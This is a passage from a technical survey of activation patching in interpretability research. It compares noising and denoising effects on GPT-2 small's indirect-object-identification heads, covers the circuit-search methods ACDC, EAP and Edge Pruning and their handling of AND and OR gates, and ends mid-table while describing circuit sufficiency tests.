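The 2026 measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which supplied the earlier figures for L9H9 and L5H5, cover all 144 heads and 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as its clean prompt but had three new names, so a sentence about Mary and John might become one about Alice, Bob and Charlie, with no name repeated. They patched each head at every token position. These are the averages for the 26 heads in the published circuit, ranked among all 144 from the most positive effect to the most negative:

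| Head | Group | $D$ | Rank by $D$ | $N$ | Rank by $N$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 0.309 | 5 | 0.177 | 15 | −0.132 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 0.257 | 6 | 0.110 | 21 | −0.146 |
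| L9H7 | Backup | 0.154 | 9 | 0.336 | 11 | 0.181 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.126 | 11 | 0.052 | 29 | −0.074 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 | −0.100 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 0.030 | 16 | 0.045 | 33 | 0.015 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.361 | 142 | −0.359 | 141 | 0.002 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 143 | −0.828 | 143 | 0.021 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |
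| L8H10 | S-Inhibition | 0.254 | 7 | 0.960 | 4 | 0.706 |
| L7H9 | S-Inhibition | 0.197 | 8 | 0.991 | 3 | 0.794 |
| L7H3 | S-Inhibition | 0.127 | 10 | 0.505 | 6 | 0.378 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| L0H10 | Duplicate-token | −0.012 | 129 | 0.172 | 16 | 0.184 |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | −0.142 | 139 | 0.181 | 14 | 0.322 |
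| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| L5H9 | Induction | 0.006 | 32 | 0.380 | 9 | 0.374 |
| L6H9 | Induction | 0.001 | 52 | 0.443 | 8 | 0.442 |
| L5H8 | Induction | 0.001 | 59 | 0.106 | 22 | 0.106 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
| L2H2 | Previous-token | −0.008 | 123 | 0.059 | 26 | 0.067 |

The name movers have large positive $D$ and negative $I$. Restoring L9H9 alone recovers about 70% of the logit difference that corrupting all 144 heads removes, but its negative interaction cancels most of this recovery in the clean run.

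L9H6 is a more extreme case. It has the second-largest $D$ of any head, yet corrupting it in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473. A researcher who ran only the noising sweep would conclude that L9H6, one of the three name movers, harms the task.

The likely reason is that the other heads affect the right name's logit differently in the two runs. In the corrupted run, a restored name mover is the only head supplying "Mary". The negative name movers can't lower its logit in the usual way, because they act on names they attend to and "Mary" isn't in the prompt. In the clean run, several heads supply "Mary" and the negative name movers lower its logit. Corrupting one name mover leaves other heads still copying the name, and the negative name movers can also lower its logit less.

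The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have the opposite pattern. Their $D$ ranges from −0.142 to 0.020, while their $N$ ranges from 0.059 to 1.082, so nearly all of their noising effect is interaction. The S-Inhibition heads are similar but have slightly higher $D$. One of them, L8H6, has the largest $N$ of all 144 heads and a $D$ of about zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the low $D$ by the fact that these heads' mechanism needs a repeated name, which the corrupted prompt lacks. The choice of names matters too. Restoring L5H5 in the run about Alice, Bob and Charlie might give the S-Inhibition heads a clean signal about which position to avoid, and the name movers might then switch from copying "Bob" to copying "Alice". But the score compares the logits of "Mary" and "John", so the switch would barely affect it. A head can therefore redirect attention correctly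 in this denoising test and still get a $D$ near zero.

The two negative name movers have negative $D$ and positive $I$. Restoring L10H7 in the corrupted run lowers the score by 1.614, while corrupting it in the clean run raises the score by 1.249. L10H7 therefore lowers the score less in the clean run, where other heads partly offset it. L11H10 lowers the score by almost the same amount in both runs.

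The induction heads also have positive $I$, but their positive $N$ distinguishes them from the negative name movers. The sign of $I$ is consistent within most groups, but among the backups, five heads have negative $I$, L9H7 has clearly positive $I$, and the other two have $I$ close to zero.

$D$ also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than its average. The averages are precise because they are taken over 1,000 pairs, but a researcher who patched only one or two prompts could easily get a different ranking.

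### What each ranking misses

A common way to propose a circuit is to rank the heads by effect and keep those at the top. If we keep the top 26 heads, noising recovers 19 of the published circuit's heads and denoising recovers 14. Together, the two lists contain 23 of the published heads. The three missing from both are L11H2 and the negative name movers, which have negative effects in both directions. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect would put these three near the top of both lists.

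Denoising misses most of the early part of the mechanism. Noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, five of them in the top 13. Denoising places only one of the nine in its top 26: L5H5, at rank 19 with a $D$ of 0.020. L5H5 ranks that high only because most heads have almost no effect. Someone who relied on denoising alone would find the heads that write the answer and most of the S-Inhibition heads, but would have little evidence of how the model detects the repetition.

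Noising gives low ranks to heads that copy the name. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by $D$ but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by $N$. The top 26 heads by $N$ include all of these except L9H0, but the top 14 include none of them. The more serious omission is L9H6, one of the circuit's main name movers, which falls from 2nd by $D$ to 142nd by $N$.

The published circuit is a useful standard for this comparison because Wang and colleagues found it by knocking out whole groups of heads and examining what individual heads attended to and copied, not by ranking heads on either effect. But the circuit is imperfect, and some of the highly ranked heads outside it may also contribute to the task.

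### How the corrupted prompt affects which heads appear

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of introducing three new ones, the rankings by $N$ and $D$ nearly agreed. But none of the four induction heads was now in the top 26 by noising, not even L5H5, which had ranked second with three new names.

Separating the ways of corrupting an IOI prompt helps explain why. The versions below are adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda, with "Mary and John … John" as the clean prompt.

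| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the right answer | The position of the repeated name |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the right answer, and the position of the repeated name | The names in the first clause |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name repeats | The names in the first clause |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any repeats | The sentence structure |

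The first version swaps the two names throughout the prompt. The second name in the first clause is still the one that repeats, so a head that records only the position of the repetition should have almost the same output on both prompts. Patching it in either direction would change very little.

Wang and colleagues had already found that the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly record position. They patched the output of these heads from prompts in which the repeated name was at a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Patching from prompts with a different repeated name at the same position lowered it by less than 8% as much.

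They also measured how much the S-Inhibition heads rely on position. These heads pass on two signals, one for the repeated name's position and one for the name itself. Patching all four heads from prompts that reversed one or both signals gave results close to

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal $t$ is 1 if unchanged, −1 if reversed and 0 if the repeated name is an unrelated one. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect. When the names traded places throughout, the patch lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. When only the second mention changed, which also moved the repetition to the other position, the patch lowered it to −3.16.

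The induction heads may have disappeared because the 2026 experiment swapped the names throughout. If it did, their activations would hardly differ between the prompts, so $N$ and $D$ would both be close to zero. Noising and denoising would agree on these heads only because the prompt pair no longer tested what they do. Close agreement between the two directions is therefore weak evidence that a sweep has found the whole mechanism.

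Substituting three new names changes everything that the circuit uses, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for finding and confirming all the relevant components, but it makes denoising unlikely to reveal the early heads. The third version in the table should work better for finding those heads. "Mary" and "John" are both still available to copy, and restoring the information about the repetition could help the name movers copy the right one.

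### Which backups respond when the name movers fail

Four of the eight backups have negative $I$ and resemble name movers, so they might stand in for the name movers. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all three name movers together and measured each backup's noising effect again. The increase in this effect is the backup's cross-interaction with the name movers as a group.

| Backup | $I$ | $N$ with name movers clean | $N$ with name movers corrupted | Increase |
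|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| L11H9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

L10H2 behaves as a backup should. It matters little while the name movers are working and about six times as much once they are corrupted. L11H2 changes even more, from harming the task to helping it. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 matter about as much after the corruption as before it, although all three resemble name movers and have negative $I$.

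This may be because Wang and colleagues chose as backups the heads with a large direct effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect had grown. A head that was already copying the right name could therefore qualify without compensating for the knockout.

The negative name mover L10H7, which is outside the backup group, shows one of the largest responses. Corrupting it normally raises the score by 1.249, but once the name movers are corrupted, corrupting it lowers the score by 0.27 ($N = 0.27$). This change of about 1.5 is larger than the combined increase in $N$ for all eight backups, about 1.06. These sums don't measure the compensation exactly, because the heads also interact with each other, but they suggest that the model keeps its answer partly because L10H7 no longer lowers the score. The 2022 study also reported that L10H7 began to help after the knockout.

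Pairwise patches also separate heads that have the same sign of $I$. The induction head L5H5 has an $N$ of 1.082, which falls to 0.579 when the S-Inhibition head L8H6 is corrupted. This makes sense if much of L5H5's information reaches the output through L8H6. Corrupting L8H6 also halves the harm done by the negative name movers, from 1.25 to 0.62 for L10H7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for L11H10. With L8H6 corrupted, L5H5 helps less and the negative name movers do less harm, so their cross-interactions with L8H6 have opposite signs.

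Gong and colleagues tested the backups separately by setting the name movers' outputs to zero. The eight backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, which helps explain why the total fell so little. When they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer.

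The researchers also tested how well different scores separated the eight backups from the other heads. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen head that isn't one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Four scores computed from the intact model had ROC-AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after removing the name movers gave 0.94. As a check, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the same ranking fell to 0.40. So removing these particular name movers reveals the backups, but general damage to the model doesn't.

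Differences in method may explain why this score is high even though the three backups barely responded in the noising experiment. The two studies removed the name movers differently, and Gong and colleagues measured changes across the model's whole output rather than in the logit difference. A head can also respond weakly and still rank above most heads, which have no role in the task.

### Witness pinning

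Witness pinning, the method of holding possible backups fixed, can also measure how much the name movers contribute. *Slaying the Hydra* applies it in both directions. For noising, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of some components downstream of the one under test. These are the witnesses.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the tested component corrupted.
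3. When the computation reaches a witness, overwrite its value with the saved clean one.
4. Let all other downstream components recompute, and measure how far the score falls.

If $M$ is the tested set of components and $W$ the set of witnesses, the pinned noising effect is

$$N_{M;W} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

where $a$ is the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. For denoising, the run starts from the corrupted prompt, so the witnesses stay at their corrupted values:

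$$D_{M;W} = Y(a', M(a), W(a')) - Y(a', M(a'), W(a'))$$

Researchers rarely know in advance which components will compensate, so *Slaying the Hydra* averages the effect over randomly chosen sets of witnesses. It compares the name movers and backups as groups:

| Group | Noising effect without pinning | Noising effect with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

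Without pinning, the backups appear to matter about five times as much as the name movers, but with pinning, the name movers matter about twice as much as the backups. The name movers' measured effect increases greatly with pinning, which means that downstream responses had been masking most of it.

The unpinned result is consistent with the single-head rankings. The backups rank lower under noising than under denoising, but so do the name movers. Two of the name movers, L9H9 and L10H0, have noising effects of 0.294 and 0.378, but the third, L9H6, has an effect of −0.473, which cancels most of their total. Using the 2022 groupings, the three name movers' effects add up to 0.20 and the eight backups' to 0.45. The backups have modest individual effects, but their total is larger partly because there are more of them.

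The sums of the single-head effects shouldn't match the group results exactly, because patching a group also includes the interactions among its members. The corrupted prompts also differed. *Slaying the Hydra* replaced only the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, so both candidate answers stayed in the prompt, whereas the single-head measurements used three new names. Still, the small unpinned effect of the name movers is close to what other experiments found. Mean ablation of all three caused a drop of about 5% of 3.56, or 0.18, and zero ablation caused a drop of 0.28.

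Pinning can block the route by which a component normally works. An induction head affects the answer mostly through the S-Inhibition heads and name movers. If an experimenter holds all of those at their clean values, corrupting the induction head will have almost no effect, and the head will look unimportant. Averaging over different witness sets reduces this problem because some sets leave the route open. In the same paper's circuit-discovery experiments, pinning every eligible downstream head gave worse circuits for GPT-2 small than pinning none. The method is therefore most useful for a component near the output, such as a name mover, where the main concern is that later heads will compensate for its loss.

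## Circuit search with noising, denoising or both

GPT-2 small has few enough attention heads for a researcher to patch each one in both directions. But a circuit can also specify the connections, or edges, through which components take input from each other, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them. Researchers usually use an automated search to choose which edges to include.

Most searches use noising. They run the model on the clean prompt and remove an edge by giving its receiver the sender's corrupted value. A denoising search runs the model on the corrupted prompt and removes an edge by giving its receiver the sender's clean value. It keeps the edges that must stay corrupted for the model to still produce its corrupted output. This is the same procedure with the two prompts swapped, so a denoising search has the same trouble with AND gates that a noising search has with OR gates.

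### Greedy edge removal

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the best-known greedy search. ACDC measures damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

1. Start with every edge in place and order the components from the output back to the input.
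2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace its value with the one from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the full model's output and the current circuit's output.
4. If the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, leave the corrupted value in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise put the clean value back and keep the edge.
5. Go on to the next edge.

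On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

Step 4 makes the search greedy, which changes the result at an OR gate. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ both feed the gate and the search tests $A_1$ first. Corrupting $A_1$ has no effect because $A_2$ keeps the gate on, so the search removes $A_1$ permanently. Corrupting $A_2$ then switches the gate off, so the search keeps $A_2$. If it had started with $A_2$, it would have kept $A_1$. With more senders, the search keeps only the last one it tests.

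A denoising search does the same at an AND gate. Restoring $A_1$ has no effect while $A_2$ is corrupted, so the search leaves $A_1$ clean. Restoring $A_2$ then changes the output because both inputs are now clean, so the search keeps only $A_2$.

This is still better than patching one edge at a time and resetting the model in between, which would miss both senders. Greedy search also finds two of the three senders in the two-out-of-three gate, where every sender has $N = D = 0$. After the search removes the first sender, the gate's output depends on both of the others, so the search keeps them. It misses the first sender in either direction, though, so running both directions in the same order doesn't recover that sender.

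Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC tests a component's incoming edges as a setting. They start with later layers and work back to earlier ones, and they report one case where the order changed their results.

### Gradient estimates

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how steeply the score changes with each value inside the network. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between an edge's values in the two forward passes gives a linear estimate of the edge's effect. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of this estimate and keeps the top $k$.

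The direction depends on which run supplies the gradient. If an edge carries $e$ in the clean run and $e'$ in the corrupted run,

$$N \approx (e - e') \cdot \nabla_e Y \,\big|_{\text{clean run}} \qquad\qquad D \approx (e - e') \cdot \nabla_e Y \,\big|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

Syed and colleagues take the gradient at the clean run, which approximates noising. Nanda's original version, attribution patching, takes it at the corrupted run, which approximates denoising. Getting both estimates requires only one backward pass through each run.

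At an OR gate, both senders are on in the clean run and the receiver is already at its ceiling, so the gradient is zero for each sender. In the toy transformer from Chen, Yang and colleagues, the OR function is flat when both heads are on, so EAP scores both heads at zero and keeps neither. The AND function has a slope of 1 when both heads are on but is flat when both are off, so an estimate of $D$ scores both AND heads at zero.

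EAP does worse than ACDC here because it scores each edge with all the others in their original state, so it misses edges whose effect appears only after a redundant edge is removed. Exact patching of single edges would miss the same heads.

The straight-line estimate also has errors of its own, and these can imitate a gap between the two directions. Suppose the score is the square of one value, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and nothing else affects it. Patching that value gives $N = D = 1$. But the slope is 2 at the clean end and 0 at the corrupted end, so the estimates are $N \approx 2$ and $D \approx 0$, and the component looks like half of an AND with no partner. In general, if the downstream function has constant curvature $H$ and the component's value changes by $\delta_M$, the estimated gap is

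$$\hat{N} - \hat{D} = I + \delta_M^{\top} H\, \delta_M$$

The extra term comes from the component's own nonlinear effect, not from the bypass. A researcher who finds a large gap between two gradient estimates for a component should therefore patch that component exactly before attributing the gap to an interaction.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on a small model completing Python documentation. EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the unpatched model as its score when it takes the gradient at the clean run, because the divergence is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero.

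The evidence on how much this matters for whole circuits is mixed. EAP matched previously published circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. At matched circuit sizes in models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy, against 79–99% for ACDC. One reason may be that ranking edges independently can select edges that don't connect to each other.

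### Learned masks

A third kind of search chooses edges by gradient descent. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of clean and corrupted values the edge carries. Training adjusts all the masks together, with the model's weights fixed, to keep the output close to the original model's with as few edges as possible. A cut-off such as 0.5 then determines which edges to keep.

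At an OR gate, the output needs only one clean sender. A second adds an edge without improving the match, so training tends to keep just one. Which sender it keeps depends on the masks' starting values, much as it depends on the testing order in ACDC.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found much smaller circuits with learned masks than by ranking components on their gradients, at every level of task performance it tested. But dropping redundant edges also makes a circuit smaller, so a small circuit may omit part of what the model uses.

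Chen, Yang and colleagues ran all three methods on their toy gates, each with two senders:

| Search | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | both | one, set by testing order | one, set by testing order | both |
| EAP | both | neither | neither | both |
| Edge Pruning | both | one, set by starting masks | one, set by starting masks | both |

All three methods found both senders of an ADDER gate in either direction.

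### Combining the two directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose searching for one circuit that satisfies both directions at once. Let $G$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit, $x$ the clean prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one. Write $p_C(x, \tilde{x})$ for the output when the model runs on $x$ but every edge outside $C$ carries its value from $\tilde{x}$, and $d$ for the distance between two outputs. The objective is

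$$\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, d\big(p_G(x),\, p_C(x, \tilde{x})\big) + d\big(p_G(\tilde{x}),\, p_C(\tilde{x}, x)\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge s$$

The constraint says that the circuit must leave out at least a share $s$ of the edges.

In the first term, the usual noising objective, we corrupt everything outside the circuit, and the output should still match the clean run. In the second term, we keep everything outside the circuit clean, and the output should still match the corrupted run. Starting from the clean prompt and corrupting only the circuit gives the same run, so the second term selects for a circuit whose corruption removes the whole behaviour.

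A noising search therefore looks for a sufficient circuit, and a denoising search looks for a necessary one. This is the reverse of what noising and denoising test for a single component, because these searches patch only what is outside the circuit.

The three methods implement the combination differently:

- ACDC adds the rise in KL divergence from the noising test to the rise from the denoising test, and removes the edge only if the sum is below $\tau$.
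- EAP adds the gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs. Both have to use the same sign convention, or the score lost under noising would cancel the score gained under denoising.
- Edge Pruning trains one set of masks for each direction and averages them. Chen, Yang and colleagues do this because training on both terms together can make their gradients interfere. An edge with a mask of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other ends up at 0.5, so whether it survives depends on the cut-off.

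Each version takes about twice the computation of a search in one direction.

To label the gates, they also compare the circuits that noising and denoising produce separately. Edges found only by noising are AND edges, those found only by denoising are OR edges, and those found by both are ADDER edges.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the method on IOI, greater-than and a syntactic agreement task, in which the model should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". For each task they built circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

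They first checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two edges with the same label from the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. For AND edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For ADDER edges, removing two changed it much more. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but the labelling nearly guarantees that result. The AND result is better evidence because the sorting rule doesn't require the second removal to have little further effect.

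They also found that ADDER gates contributed more to the output than AND or OR gates, which fits Mueller's expectation that most causes have additive effects. Some of this difference comes from the sorting rule, though, because an edge with a very large effect under both noising and denoising will usually end up in both circuits.

Next they looked at how much the circuits changed from run to run. They extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. The table gives the average disagreement under noising alone minus the average under the combined method, on IOI:

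| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The difference is positive in all of these cases and on the other two tasks, so the combined circuits are more consistent. It grows with circuit size, which Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute to bigger circuits having more OR gates. But it hardly grows as a share of the circuit's edges. It stays between 2% and 3.5% for ACDC and rises only from about 8% to 10% for Edge Pruning. The paper's table doesn't give the two averages separately, so we can't tell what share of the variation the second direction removed.

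EAP has the smallest differences, which makes sense if it consistently leaves out OR edges instead of including some of them. So a search can produce stable circuits that are still incomplete.

With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined method found circuits no more faithful than noising alone did, and denoising alone did worse. We would expect this because reproducing the clean output requires every AND edge but only one edge from each OR gate, and a noising search already finds those. The combined method also keeps the other OR edges, which count toward the fixed number of edges, so it is reasonable that it only matches noising at the same size.

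EAP was the exception. Its noising circuits were clearly less faithful than its combined ones, presumably because they were missing whole OR gates. Adding the second direction therefore seems most worthwhile in practice for gradient methods, where it requires only one more backward pass.

Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as mostly theoretical. But removing their circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, so denoising does find edges that matter.

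### How far to trust the gate labels

The sorting rule depends on how many edges each search keeps. Suppose every edge in a model is additive, so that $N = D$, and both searches rank the edges in the same order. If the noising circuit keeps the top 100 and the denoising circuit keeps the top 60, the rule labels the 40 edges that only the noising circuit keeps as AND edges, though the model contains no AND gate.

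Chen, Yang and colleagues recognise this problem. They held a noising circuit at 100 edges, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and measured how often ADDER edges seemed mislabelled. When the denoising circuit was too small, many ADDER edges appeared as AND edges, and when it was too large, many appeared as OR edges. The errors were acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they used equal sizes in their experiments.

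Giving the two sets the same number of edges also forces the rule to produce as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model contains. This is because the number of edges found only in the first set must then equal the number found only in the second. Chen, Yang and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges with ACDC, and attributed this to ACDC not ranking edges by effect. The size matching may account for some of the similarity.

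Greedy searches and learned masks also have trouble with the rule because they find one edge of the gates they can't fully recover. Take a two-sender gate and an ACDC search that tests $A_1$ first:

| Gate | Kept by noising | Kept by denoising | Label for $A_1$ | Label for $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $A_1$, $A_2$ | $A_2$ | AND | ADDER |
| OR | $A_2$ | $A_1$, $A_2$ | OR | ADDER |

One sender in each gate gets the wrong label, even without noise. EAP avoids this in the ideal case because it keeps neither sender in the weaker direction.

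The cut-off alone can also create a gate label. An edge just above it under noising and just below it under denoising counts as AND, even if its $N$ and $D$ are almost the same. Anyone who has measured both effects could instead report $I$ for each edge, which needs no size matching and shows how far apart the two effects are.

### Using the labels in unlearning

In *CLUE*, the same team (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then applied the labels to unlearning, making a model lose some knowledge while keeping its other abilities. They use Edge Pruning in both directions to find one circuit for the material to forget and another for a task to retain. They turn each circuit into a logical formula in which every component is either kept (1) or changed (0). A solver then looks for an assignment that switches the forget circuit off and leaves the retain circuit on.

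The gate types determine which assignments are possible. Suppose the forget circuit is $A \wedge B$ and the retain circuit is $A \vee B$. Changing either component and keeping the other meets both goals. If the forget circuit is $A \vee B$ and the retain circuit is $B \wedge C$, then $A$ has to change, $C$ has to stay, and $B$ would have to both change and stay. *CLUE* calls $B$ a conflict neuron and trains it on both goals, but trains components like $A$ only to forget.

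The formulas have no ADDER gates. In the forget circuit, an ADDER becomes an OR, because every sender has to change before the behaviour is completely gone. In the retain circuit, it becomes an AND, because losing any sender weakens the behaviour. How an edge is treated in the forget circuit therefore depends only on whether the denoising search found it, and in the retain circuit only on whether the noising search did. Mistaking an ADDER for an OR doesn't change the forget circuit, but mistaking it for an AND does.

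In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and retain the ability to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

| Method | Error rate on hazardous questions | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on unrelated tasks | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.445 | 0.727 | 0.624 | – |
| WAGLE (earlier method) | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.384 | 90% |
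| CLUE | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.388 | 58% |

CLUE made the model forget slightly more than WAGLE did and left it much better at the retained task. CLUE also did better in most other pairings of tasks, but both methods badly damaged the model's general abilities.

It is unclear how much the gate labels contributed. In this experiment the solver classed 44% of the components as conflict neurons and under 4% as forget neurons, so most of the training used both goals anyway. The ablations in the main experiments changed the masks, the order of training and the loss functions, but none replaced the labels, for instance by treating every gate as an AND, or built the circuits from noising alone.

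### Tracking circuits through post-training

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with several of the same authors, gives a reason for caution about such gains. It used the combined search to follow circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. It used the gate labels to count conflicts between tasks, because two circuits can share a component without conflict if one of them has a redundant alternative.

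The circuits moved during training, with larger changes in attention than in MLP layers. This is a problem for any method that locates a circuit first and then trains only those components. On an arithmetic task, training 800 components chosen from the circuit gave no substantial advantage over training 800 chosen at random, though both did better than training the whole model. The benefit may have come simply from training fewer parameters.

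The circuit had a small advantage in unlearning hazardous biology knowledge. The error rate on the material to forget was 0.736 with the circuit, 0.716 with random components and 0.685 with the whole model, while accuracy on the retained task was 0.457, 0.441 and 0.467, respectively. *Navigating by Old Maps* suggests that a circuit for factual knowledge found before training stays more accurate because such circuits depend more on MLP layers, which change less.

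When the researchers chose components from the circuit found after fine-tuning, accuracy on arithmetic improved substantially. So the circuits contained useful information, but it became outdated during fine-tuning. Neither this study nor *CLUE* compared the combined search with noising alone on its final task, so neither shows whether adding denoising was worthwhile.

### Scoring sets of heads instead

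*Slaying the Hydra* makes that comparison, with a search method called JuntaLearner. Instead of testing components one at a time, it learns which sets of attention heads have large effects together:

1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the search is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, patch each set as a whole and measure its effect.
3. Adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
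4. Repeat with smaller sets. For GPT-2 small the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
5. Rank the heads by how consistently training favoured them.

The researchers trained it on three objectives. One was the set's noising effect $N$ and another was $N + D$. The last was a soft minimum,

$$-\kappa \log\left(e^{-N/\kappa} + e^{-D/\kappa}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant, so that a set scores well only if both effects are large.

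They ran 572 training configurations across GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five tasks, and used a statistical model to estimate each setting's effect. They scored the circuits on faithfulness, on the damage from corrupting the circuit ("kill"), and on that damage minus the average damage to other tasks ("net"). Training on $N$ alone did at least as well as either combination, though every difference was small compared with the uncertainty. Over the 18 comparisons (two combined objectives, three models and three scores), adding $D$ lowered the estimated result by between 0 and 0.7 posterior standard deviations.

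Two of the three scores, kill and net, favour $N$ by definition, because kill is the circuit's own noising effect, rescaled, and net is based on kill. Faithfulness is the closest to a test of $D$, because it measures what remains when the other heads are corrupted. Adding $D$ didn't improve faithfulness either, which is more informative than the results for kill and net.

The comparison with MAttr, a rival method that trains by patching everything outside the circuit, suggests that the direction of training still matters. MAttr beat JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in 8 of 15 model-task combinations, but lost on kill in 12 and on net in 13. *Slaying the Hydra* attributes this to the training objectives, since each method did best on the score closest to what it was trained for.

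Noising sets of components can also show that both senders of an OR gate matter, if the search draws them together. Denoising is most useful for finding components like these, which noising one component at a time misses. JuntaLearner can already find them by patching sets, so its result is evidence against adding $D$ to a search over sets, but much weaker evidence against running both directions when patching heads one at a time.

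Even so, redundancy may matter less for these scores than the gate examples suggest. Ranking heads by their exact individual $N$, keeping the sign, averaged 0.64 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.47 on net. JuntaLearner's default settings averaged 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48, and tuning it for each task raised these to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54. Ranking by the absolute size of $N$ did worse, at 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40, so keeping the sign made more difference here than moving from single heads to sets.

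The researchers excluded training on $D$ alone, so their experiments can't show which direction is better by itself. They also judged each ranking only by how well it picked out a circuit. A researcher can't tell from a ranking whether a head has a backup or needs a partner, and still has to measure $N$ and $D$ separately to find out.

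## Testing a whole circuit for sufficiency and necessity

A search or a ranking only proposes a circuit. The researcher still has to test the set as a whole, because components interact and their separate effects don't predict their joint effect. An experimenter can start from either prompt and overwrite either the circuit or everything outside it, which gives four tests:

| Test | Starting prompt | Overwritten part | Result if the claim holds | Claim |
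|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise the outside | clean | everything outside the circuit, with corrupted values | behaviour survives | The circuit can produce the behaviour by itself |
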